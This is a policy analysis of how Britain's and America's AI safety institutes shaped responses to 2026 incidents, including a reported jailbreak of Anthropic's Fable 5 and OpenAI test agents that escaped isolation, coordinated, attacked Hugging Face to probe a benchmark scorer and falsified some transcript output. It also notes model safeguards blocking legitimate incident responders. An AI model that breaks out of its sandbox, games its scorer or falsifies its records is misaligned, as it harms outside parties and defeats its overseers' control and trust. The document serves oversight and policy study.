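| Security agency | The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) can warn and advise organisations at risk | The director of the NSA can decide that a model is a "covered frontier model" |
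| Responsible department | The technology secretary can press a developer to act | The commerce secretary can impose export controls |
| Head of government's office | The prime minister can press a developer to act | White House offices can ask a developer to limit a release |

American officials therefore have more power over a model than British ones, partly because the leading developers are American companies. But they are not required to listen to CAISI.

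UK AISI seems to be better connected. According to Transformer, it works with the NCSC and contributes to regulation elsewhere in government, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister. Its work with the NCSC is useful even when nobody can restrict a model, because a warning that models can now carry out a certain kind of attack helps organisations defend themselves.

The purpose of CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce is to bring experts from other agencies into the testing itself. These experts can presumably also brief their own superiors, but that is a less direct route to a decision than an adviser in the prime minister's office. Anthropic's list of the American offices it dealt with in spring 2026 includes CAISI and "relevant national security agencies" but not the taskforce.

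In Britain, by contrast, no minister is publicly known to have tried to stop a frontier model on UK AISI's advice. The institute's closeness to Downing Street therefore shows that it can get a hearing, but not that the government would follow its advice over objections.

### The response to Mythos Preview

Anthropic itself made the most important decision about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when it withheld the model from the public and instead gave access to organisations that defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. UK AISI's tests gave officials an independent reason to take Anthropic's caution seriously, because Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network.

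The American response took longer. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) that it had worked with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind President Trump's executive order of 2 June, so the work began around 21 April. It involved the White House offices of the national cyber director and of science and technology policy, the Treasury, the Commerce Department (including CAISI) and the security agencies. CAISI, one participant among several, changed directors that same month.

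The main dispute was about how much power the government should have, and better measurements of Mythos Preview would not have settled it. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Trump first delayed an order that would have created a voluntary reporting system because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. A few weeks later he signed a slimmer version, which ruled out mandatory licences and let the NSA's director, not CAISI, decide which models it covers.

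Mythos also became an informal threshold. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that in June an administration official said other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The official added that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration so that the government could first strengthen its own defences.

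Such a threshold depends on comparing models, which the institutes do best. But the official did not explain what "Mythos level" meant or who would measure it. Whether a model reached that level could vary with the test, since GPT-5.5 had completed UK AISI's simulated attack as often as the first version of Mythos Preview.

### What testers knew before the June release

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict safeguards, including filters that passed suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

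Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. It said none had found a universal jailbreak that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

However, CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, cites Anthropic's own report that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer work by agents within days. CNAS does not call this jailbreak universal, which may explain how both statements can be true. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

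An official who had read these results would have expected somebody to get past part of Fable's defences soon after release. On learning that Amazon had done so, the official would have asked the narrower question of whether its method gave attackers anything they could not already get. It is not publicly known whether the people who made the 12 June decision had read the results.

It is harder to establish what CAISI knew. The system card's contents pages list four sections on UK AISI's tests, covering cyber capability, safeguards, alignment and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning, but none under CAISI's name. Transformer writes that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, which could mean just before or just after the release.

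A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and that the government had not objected. CEPA, another Washington think tank, goes further and says the government reviewed and cleared the model before launch. "Cleared" is probably too strong, because CAISI had no power to approve a model and the executive order had not created a permit. An institute can finish its tests without anyone in government deciding that the release is acceptable.

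### From Amazon's report to the order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to point out weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated one. Amazon took its report to the administration two days after the model's release. The times below are Eastern and come from Axios, except for the letter's arrival time, which comes from Anthropic.

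| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon calls senior officials; at least five other companies also call by Friday morning |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 1 p.m. | By an Anthropic source's account, the government gives the company 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control letter |
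| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |

About a day passed between Amazon's first calls and the shutdown. An experienced institute is supposed to be most useful on timescales this short, because there is no time to design new tests.

Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke by phone with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent before the administration issued its demand. According to Transformer, which cites reporting by Politico, the officials in the discussions were Bessent, Commerce Secretary Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, the Commerce official in charge of export controls and three White House staff. Chris Fall, then the head of CAISI, was not among them.

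Fall had reportedly been briefed on the model, but his technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration took place on the Monday after the order. The available evidence suggests that officials did not seriously consult CAISI until the models were already offline, though someone may have called CAISI on the Friday without reporters learning of it. Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on what happened.

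The order came as a letter from Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that the order applied to every location outside the United States and to all foreign persons inside it. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including American companies using the models for defence. Anyone familiar with how the service worked could have predicted this, but it is unclear whether the officials intended it.

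### What each side said about the danger

The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, and the government has not published its reasoning. Most of what is known about its case comes from officials and their associates speaking to reporters. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and would have avoided the order if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access. According to Fortune (2026), senior officials called the controls a last resort after hours of trying to get the company to cooperate.

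Anthropic's side told reporters that the 90-minute deadline came without warning. The two accounts may be compatible, because officials could have spent the morning pressing Anthropic about the bypass without saying that they considered the model a national security threat.

Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* summarises a Semafor report that the government also suspected a group linked to China of having used the same method. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised it with the company, and that the company blocks access from China. If the suspicion was well founded, the case for acting quickly was stronger than Amazon's report alone would suggest. Neither institute could have settled the matter by testing, because testing a safeguard does not show who has already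 broken it.

Most outside experts thought the order was disproportionate. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and once advised on an international agreement on export controls, read the Amazon research. She said in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* that Fable 5 had at first refused the researchers' request, and that they then needed several manual steps to get what they wanted. She considered the result ordinary defensive work, in which people find a flaw, fix it and test the repair.

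Dozens of practitioners signed an open letter asking for the controls to be lifted. They argued that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that other commercial and open models could reproduce the reported results.

These experts are independent of the government but have some connection to the dispute. Anthropic chose to give Moussouris the report, and many of the signatories use such models in their work. Moussouris wrote that professionals would stake their reputations on the belief that the paper's contents, whatever they were, did not justify weakening their defences, which implies that at least some of them signed without reading it. The letter is therefore better evidence of how much defenders value the model than of how serious the bypass was.

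### How the models came back

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested other models on the tasks from the Amazon report. Several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic named eight models it had tested on the demonstration, and all eight, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code.

This was the most informative test of the episode. It needed only the report and access to other models, so an institute that already had both could probably have run it within a day. Public accounts do not mention CAISI doing so before the order. However, the comparison covers only the examples that Amazon tried, and a method that unlocks an easy task might also unlock a harder one that weaker models cannot do. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no ability specific to Mythos, but CNAS still described the severity as contested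 on 26 June.

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which by the company's own measurement blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but rejects harmless programming requests more often. The company wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the earlier and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

This is Anthropic's account of the government testers' judgment, and Anthropic gave no date, method or figures for it. CAISI could not easily confirm or qualify the statement, because the administration had stopped it from publishing its assessments that month. As a result, the public knows the testers' opinion only through Anthropic, the company they tested.

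If the account is accurate, it matters when CAISI formed its favourable view of the old safeguards. If it did so before 12 June, officials either did not hear their own experts or overruled them. If it did so afterwards, the view could not have affected the order, and the question is why nobody asked sooner. A favourable view does not prove that the order was unreasonable, because safeguards can be very strong overall and still fail against one method.

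On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations for the time being, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

CAISI's tests probably mattered more at this stage. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA, and CAISI was the part of his department best able to do the analysis. But Transformer reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were already pressing the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. CAISI may have helped officials justify a decision they wanted to make anyway. Its findings can't be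 credited with changing the outcome without evidence that the controls would otherwise have stayed.

Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Less than a month after Trump signed an order ruling out mandatory licences, his commerce secretary announced that the government had approved a model.

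### The delay of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to partners approved by the government. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch.

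| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason that officials or sources gave | A reported bypass of the safeguards | Capabilities similar to those of Mythos |
| Means | A legal order | A request |
| When the government intervened | Three days after release | Before release |
| Immediate effect | Nobody had access | About 20 approved companies had access |
| CAISI's known part | Testing, then meetings after the order | A peripheral one, according to Transformer |

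OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. On 24 June, Altman spoke with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. This gave testers some leverage, because an unfinished test could hold up the release, but it gave CAISI no special role, because other agencies could also test the model.

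Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need the government's approval for each customer. The company argued that Sol, the model's strongest version, was better at helping people find and repair weaknesses than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. It accepted the limits as a short-term step but objected to making them permanent. According to CNA, Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government picking the customers.

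His distinction is useful because a test can show what a model can do, but not which 20 companies should have it. Choosing them requires knowing how secure the companies are and how important their work is, and other parts of government are more likely to know this than a model-testing centre. The administration later approved a wider release, and again public accounts do not attribute the change to a particular test result.

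The earlier contact probably made this case calmer, since it gave officials a month to examine GPT-5.6 and OpenAI time to prepare for restrictions. However, Anthropic had also given notice of its release and shared its models for testing. The difference was that in Anthropic's case, nobody in government objected until Amazon called.

### A proposed scale for safeguard bypasses

During the Fable dispute, Anthropic called the bypass narrow, while officials treated it as a threat to national security. There was no agreed measure for comparing the two views. On 30 June Anthropic proposed a measure it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

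In a more detailed draft, Anthropic named it the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the bypass on four questions and adds up the results:

- Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- Breadth: for how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
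- Ease of weaponization: how much effort and skill does it take to turn the bypass into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily could an attacker obtain the method?

The total sets a minimum level. Assessors can assign a higher one if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because nobody can fix the problem soon. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass goes into the lowest category.

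This last rule would have decided the Fable case. If Anthropic is right that weaker public models could do everything in the Amazon report, the capability gain was zero and the bypass was CJS-0. If the method could have unlocked a capability that no other model offered, the score would have been higher and the remaining questions would have mattered. The dispute depends on a comparison with existing models, and UK AISI and CAISI have better material for that than almost anyone else outside the companies.

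The rule also has a weakness when applied to general hacking ability. Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw before anyone knew of it would have scored high, but the same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense for a single known flaw, but for general hacking ability, each powerful model that a company releases raises the baseline for the next one, so bypasses could receive low scores while the total danger grows. An institute could correct for this by also reporting the score against the tools available a year or two earlier.

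CNAS proposed a rival scale with four different questions: how many kinds of request a bypass works for, how dangerous the unlocked material is, how many people could reproduce the method, and how much "depth" the bypass has. Depth means whether it works only in a single exchange or also in a long conversation or extended work by an agent. Anthropic's draft has no separate score for depth, although it was a notable feature of UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable, which took hours for single exchanges and days for agents.

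The bigger difference is who would score the bypasses. CNAS wants a permanent process in which CAISI and the NSA receive reports of bypasses, reproduce the bypasses, try them on other companies' models and rate them. Under this process, Amazon's report would have gone to CAISI on the Thursday evening. Anthropic's scale would be useful to officials too, but a developer that rates a bypass of its own model has an interest in a low score.

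Anthropic promised to tell the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards for independent testing, and assign staff to work alongside government evaluators before major releases. These voluntary commitments would improve CAISI's information but would not oblige anyone to consult it.

The scale seems to have remained a proposal. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, the model's system card still linked to the draft, which suggests that no final version had replaced it. The draft covers only hacking, so a government facing a bypass that unlocked help with a biological weapon would need different categories and could not rely on a comparison with software tools.

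### Why CAISI had so little influence

Weak legal authority is the simplest explanation. CAISI could not require Anthropic to wait or Commerce Secretary Lutnick to ask for CAISI's view. A law requiring the secretary to get a technical assessment before restricting a model would at least have ensured that he received one.

CAISI's weak authority allowed officials to leave it out, but doesn't explain why they did. Jassy had no legal authority over the decision either, yet his company's warning set it in motion. UK AISI also lacks regulatory powers, but appears to have more influence in its own government than CAISI does. When a decision takes a day, whose calls the treasury secretary answers may matter more than who has formal authority.

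The lack of a severity scale made the argument harder to settle, and CNAS considers the missing process one of the main lessons of the episode. But it does little to explain why CAISI was peripheral. CAISI was also peripheral when the government intervened over GPT-5.6, and a source told Axios that the reason for that intervention was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, which a scale for rating bypasses would not have covered. In April, according to CNAS, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. That bypass was presumably broader than Amazon's, but the US government did not restrict GPT-5.5. Officials evidently cared more about how capable the model was, or who had made it, than about how broad the bypass was.

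The remaining possibility is that they decided on grounds that CAISI's tests did not address. The most obvious candidate is hostility towards Anthropic, which was already in dispute with the Pentagon and on its blacklist. One source told Axios that the lasting effect would be that companies "will not screw with the White House", and The Decoder also read the order as a message of that kind. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the order.

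Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser and frequent critic of Anthropic, denied any link to earlier disputes and described the problem as easy to resolve. The restriction on GPT-5.6, which came within two weeks, gives his denial some support because it showed that Anthropic was not the only target. Zvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who could not tell whether the motive was to punish Anthropic or an extreme concern for national security.

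Some of the other possible grounds were legitimate. Officials may have had intelligence about foreign users, or wanted time to secure government systems. They may also have concluded that a company that dismissed one warning would dismiss a more serious one. CAISI's tests could not resolve any of these concerns, although its staff could have told officials how strong Amazon's evidence was.

This third explanation fits both cases best if it includes security judgments as well as politics. Weak authority then made it easy for officials to go around CAISI, and a severity scale would have helped only if someone had asked the centre to use it. The order's reasoning could still change this conclusion. The Commerce Department could settle much of the question by releasing the dates when CAISI briefed officials about Fable 5, without revealing how the bypass worked.

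## What an acute crisis would require of the institutes

In June 2026 US officials forced Fable 5 offline within about a day, apparently without seriously consulting CAISI first. If they had consulted it, its testers would have faced questions that only partly overlap with those they answer in pre-deployment testing. Five of these crisis questions would come up in almost any acute AI crisis.

| Question | Relevant experience from routine testing | Missing element |
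|---|---|---|
| Is the report true? | Reading transcripts, and spotting faulty setups and cheating | Fast access to the developer's logs, and practice with records that an agent may have altered |
| How capable is the system? | Comparing a new model with earlier ones on the same tasks | Results for models that developers use only internally, and for large groups of agents |
| Can it be contained? | Building sandboxes and stopping the institute's own runs | Knowledge of outside networks, and authority over other people's machines |
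| Do other models share the fault? | Running one test on several developers' models | Current access to every leading model, and a way to reproduce the fault within hours |
| What would stopping it cost? | Almost none | A list of who depends on the model and what they could use instead |

Testers are best prepared to judge how capable a system is and whether other models share its fault, because they can do both by running familiar tasks on several models. They are least prepared to estimate how much disruption a shutdown would cause, because no pre-deployment test covers which hospitals or banks use a model. The developer and its customers hold most of that information.

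It can remain unclear for days whether a report is even true. On the night of 26 November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits, detected an attempt to break into its systems and began taking services offline. Four days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, and added in the same answer that the government was confirming it. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that other government statements that day did not go as far.

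The DWP said it was investigating with the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). It did not mention UK AISI, whose testers might have helped judge whether an AI agent was involved. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, because ordinary attack software is fast too. But someone who has read hundreds of transcripts from cyber ranges may recognise how an agent changes its approach after a failure.

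### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a large public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

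| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test runs | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 |
| 29 July | Independent investigators arrive at OpenAI | 18 |
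| 26 August | OpenAI and the investigators publish separate reports | 46 |

Agents were still active inside OpenAI when the attack might have seemed over. Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems by the time OpenAI contacted it, but agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July. An official who read Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July would have had good reason to want the agents stopped but would not have known whom to call. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said the company did not know at first where the attack came from, according to KBC's *Firm hacked by rogue OpenAI models*.

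OpenAI also did not know at first that the agents were its own. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. No test of the model's abilities would have shown whose agents they were, which was the most urgent question that week.

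OpenAI had warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident after agents' activity caused an outage. It fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed testing. The people handling the July incident did not know what the team had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on others.

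### Who investigated, and on what terms

OpenAI investigated its own systems and had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its understanding. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, to examine why the agents behaved as they did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of that examination.

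The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running AI models. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the company's planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

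They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded output, always on a small scale. Testers who normally treat the transcript as the definitive record of a run would have to check it against another source.

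Reading the evidence took far longer than an acute crisis would allow. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. After the first visit they had questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and after the second they pointed out that it was incomplete. OpenAI gave them a fuller set for the third visit, 17 days after the first. It took this long even though the company was cooperating and all three investigators knew the field well. An institute asked for advice on the first evening would have had a small part of this material, selected by the company under suspicion.

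No government institute is publicly known to have had comparable access. *UK government probes OpenAI breach after 'unprecedented' hack* (Koopman, 2026) reported on 22 July that the British government was looking into the attack. A government spokesperson said the same week that UK AISI was studying the system's behaviour and continuing to work with OpenAI on safeguards. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7* complained that neither the institute nor the NCSC had published anything, and that the only official response had come from a minister. CAISI has no publicly known role in the investigation.

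UK AISI's earlier tests of GPT-5.6 Sol were useful in one way. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) cited them as evidence that models could sustain long cyberattacks, and said the incident implied that models could do so in real settings. But GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no pre-deployment test would have covered it.

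The institute also had trouble applying what it was studying. On 25 July, within days of the spokesperson's statement, it began the cyber runs in which its own agents acted against outsiders. Unlike OpenAI, it had given its agents internet access. The news that agents had attacked an outside company to get around a hard test was an obvious reason to reconsider that access.

### Three Mile Island: an experienced regulator makes a mistake

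Two emergencies outside AI show more directly what happens when officials with routine experience have to advise on a crisis. Early on 28 March 1979, a stuck valve let cooling water escape from a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the core was severely damaged. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had licensed the plant and knew its design well. President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny to investigate the accident, and its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), describes how the NRC performed.

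By the third day, hydrogen had collected at the top of the reactor vessel. NRC staff near Washington feared that radiation was splitting water and adding oxygen to the gas, which could then explode. They asked outside laboratories for help, and the estimates they got seemed to support this fear. News of a possible explosion reached the public on Saturday evening. On Sunday, Victor Stello, an NRC engineer at the site, argued that the calculation was wrong because the surplus hydrogen would recombine with any oxygen. He was still arguing with Roger Mattson, who had led the analysis, minutes before Carter arrived at the plant. By that afternoon, the agency's experts had accepted that there was no danger of an explosion.

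Plants of this type normally add hydrogen to their cooling water to keep oxygen levels down, and this fact settled the matter. The agency therefore had access to the right knowledge, but for about two days the people advising its leaders did not apply it. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the NRC was too preoccupied with licensing. The NRC's reviews had concentrated on large, sudden pipe breaks and neglected smaller leaks that develop slowly and depend on what the operators do.

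Routine work helped in some respects. The agency could quickly find specialists and laboratories, and Stello, who raised the objection, worked there. But information passed through long chains of phone calls, and the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, said on the Friday that he and Pennsylvania's governor were operating "almost totally in the blind". The mistake had consequences even though nothing exploded. The commission found that mental stress was the accident's main health effect, and it criticised the agency for not telling the public clearly that it had been wrong.

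Lessons from a near miss at another plant could have prevented the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators made a similar mistake, cutting back the emergency water. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but these did not reach Three Mile Island in time. OpenAI's failure to connect what its staff saw in May with the July incident is uncomfortably similar.

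The comparison has limits. The chemistry of water and hydrogen is the same in every reactor, so an expert could show that the fear was unfounded, but nobody could show by calculation that a group of agents will stop at a certain point. The reactor was also in one known place, and the NRC had legal powers over its owner that neither AI institute has over a developer. The NRC overestimated the danger, whereas testers who have watched dozens of models do no serious harm might be more likely to underestimate it.

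### The ash closure of 2010: a missing number

On 14 April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began sending ash towards Europe. Ash can melt inside a jet engine and stop it, and in 1982 it stopped all four engines of a British Airways plane over Java. International guidance therefore told pilots to avoid ash altogether. Britain closed its airspace on 15 April, and much of northern Europe did the same. Over the following week airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights.

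The Met Office, Britain's weather service, could forecast where the ash would drift, but regulators had no agreed ash concentration below which flying was safe, because engine makers had never committed to one. Airlines can usually fly around an ash cloud, so nobody had needed the number urgently until ash covered some of the busiest airspace in the world.

Under pressure from airlines, which were running their own test flights, regulators and manufacturers reviewed the data on engines that had been exposed to ash. On 20 April the UK's Civil Aviation Authority adopted a limit of two milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air, and flights resumed that night. In May it allowed flights at up to four milligrams for a limited time, if the airline had the manufacturers' agreement.

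Routine work had produced the forecasts, the engine data and the contacts needed to reach agreement in days. Forecasters and air traffic controllers had also rehearsed ash warnings, but the rehearsals did not fix the main weakness, which was that the warnings did not specify how much ash was unsafe to fly through. The AI institutes may be in a similar position, since they can publish a careful report on a model without having to say what result would justify switching it off.

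The closure also shows the value of a default. Flights stopped under existing guidance, so no official had to win an argument to stop them, and the experts then had to work out when it was safe to restart. An AI system, by contrast, usually keeps running until someone persuades the developer or a government to stop it, and the evidence is weakest at the beginning.

AI testers would find it harder to agree on a number in five days. Ash concentration is a physical quantity, and engine makers had decades of experience with damaged engines. No single measurement captures how dangerous an agent is, and an agent may adapt to attempts to stop it. Grounded planes were also safe while the experts talked, whereas agents already on outside networks could continue to do damage. In both cases, regulators depend on companies with a financial interest in the answer. Aviation regulators doubled the ash limit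 within a month, which could reflect better evidence, commercial pressure or both.

### What would make experience usable

Both emergencies suggest that an institute needs arrangements for its knowledge to reach a decision in time. Some of these exist already.

| Measure | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Standing access to deployed models | By voluntary agreement, with an interruption in 2026 | By voluntary agreement with five developers |
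| Cleared staff on call | No public rota for outside incidents | Can work in classified settings; no public rota |
| Crisis exercises | Response planning announced in October 2026 | None announced |
| Thresholds agreed beforehand | None published | A classified cyber threshold under the NSA's control, for unreleased models |
| Authority to speak to leaders | Briefs the prime minister | No formal right; informal reporting to the White House |

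**Access to models and logs.** Regular contact with a developer can lead to fast fixes. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. By then, UK AISI was testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week with non-public tools. A team that already had this kind of access would not have to spend the first day of a crisis arranging it.

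But access to deployed models would have been of little use in July, because the model that did most of the damage was internal. The institutes would have needed OpenAI's logs and a way to test models that the company had no plans to release. Several recent proposals would provide such access. Dario Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November 2026, would place independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. An Australian parliamentary committee has recommended similar evaluators. Under the committee's plan, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), regulators could not use mandatory incident reports to penalise the companies that filed them, but could still investigate independently.

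Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may go easy on it. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. Government staff with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

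Defenders also need models during an attack. According to Information Matters, Hugging Face's engineers tried to analyse the attack with American models, but the safeguards blocked their requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The engineers used a Chinese open-weight model instead. An institute could arrange in advance for responders to have less restricted versions of models. Before recommending that a model be shut down, it should know whether responders are using it.

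In an acute crisis, the institutes would need incidents to be reported earlier. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue the attack shows that information-sharing requirements need to be stronger. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* also notes that what policymakers learn depends on voluntary disclosure. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require the organisations it covers to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

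A 24-hour deadline would have saved little time once OpenAI knew that it was responsible, since the company went public the next day. The nine days before that were the larger problem. A duty to report agents' unauthorised internet access, even when it harmed nobody, could have alerted an institute in late May. METR has proposed that companies systematically log such cases and that independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An institute would have to sort through many trivial reports to find the important ones, but its staff would learn from failures they had not caused.

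An institute would need 24 people with security clearances to keep a specialist on call at all times in each of four areas (cyber, biology and chemistry, safeguards, and the behaviour of agents), if each person were on call one week in six. At an assumed cost of $250,000 each, their pay and overheads would come to $6 million a year, or 60% of CAISI's annual appropriation. Most of that money would still fund ordinary testing, since people on call do their usual jobs unless they are called. A small institute could share a rota with the NCSC or its American equivalents, though a cyber specialist may not know how to read an agent's transcript.

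Federally funded research centres could also keep a few people ready to help the institutes in an emergency. The Federation of American Scientists already wants such centres to assess models before release. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from developers. The people on standby would need clearances and current access to the models, or they would spend the first day learning what the institute's staff already know.

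**Agreed thresholds.** A simple model shows what officials could settle in advance. Let *p* be the probability that a reported danger is real, *L* the expected loss if it is real and nobody acts, and *C* the cost of stopping the system. If stopping would prevent the loss, it is worth doing when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*.

If a shutdown would cost £50 million and a real attack £1 billion (both invented figures), the minister should stop the system when the chance that the danger is real exceeds 5%. If the developer can instead disable only the agent features for a few hours, at a cost of £5 million, and this would prevent the same loss, a chance above 0.5% is enough. A list of partial measures agreed with each company would therefore let officials act on weaker evidence. Testers can help to estimate the chance that the danger is real and judge whether a partial measure would work,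 but ministers have to decide how much disruption to accept, which they could do before the crisis.

The formula can also give false confidence. If someone sets *L* at £100 billion, the threshold for a full shutdown falls to 0.05%, and almost any alarm would justify a shutdown. Nobody can measure a probability that small from a few hours of evidence. Thresholds are more useful when they refer to things people can check, such as whether agents are active outside the developer's network or whether the developer can account for all of them. The existing American threshold doesn't do this job because it applies only to unreleased models.

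A crisis exercise could give testers two hours, an incomplete log and a company that disputes the report, and have them brief an official who wants a yes-or-no answer. It should continue until the official decides, because an exercise that ended with the warning would miss the kind of gap between warning and decision that closed Europe's airspace. Four one-day exercises a year with 20 participants each would take 80 working days, about a third of one employee's year.

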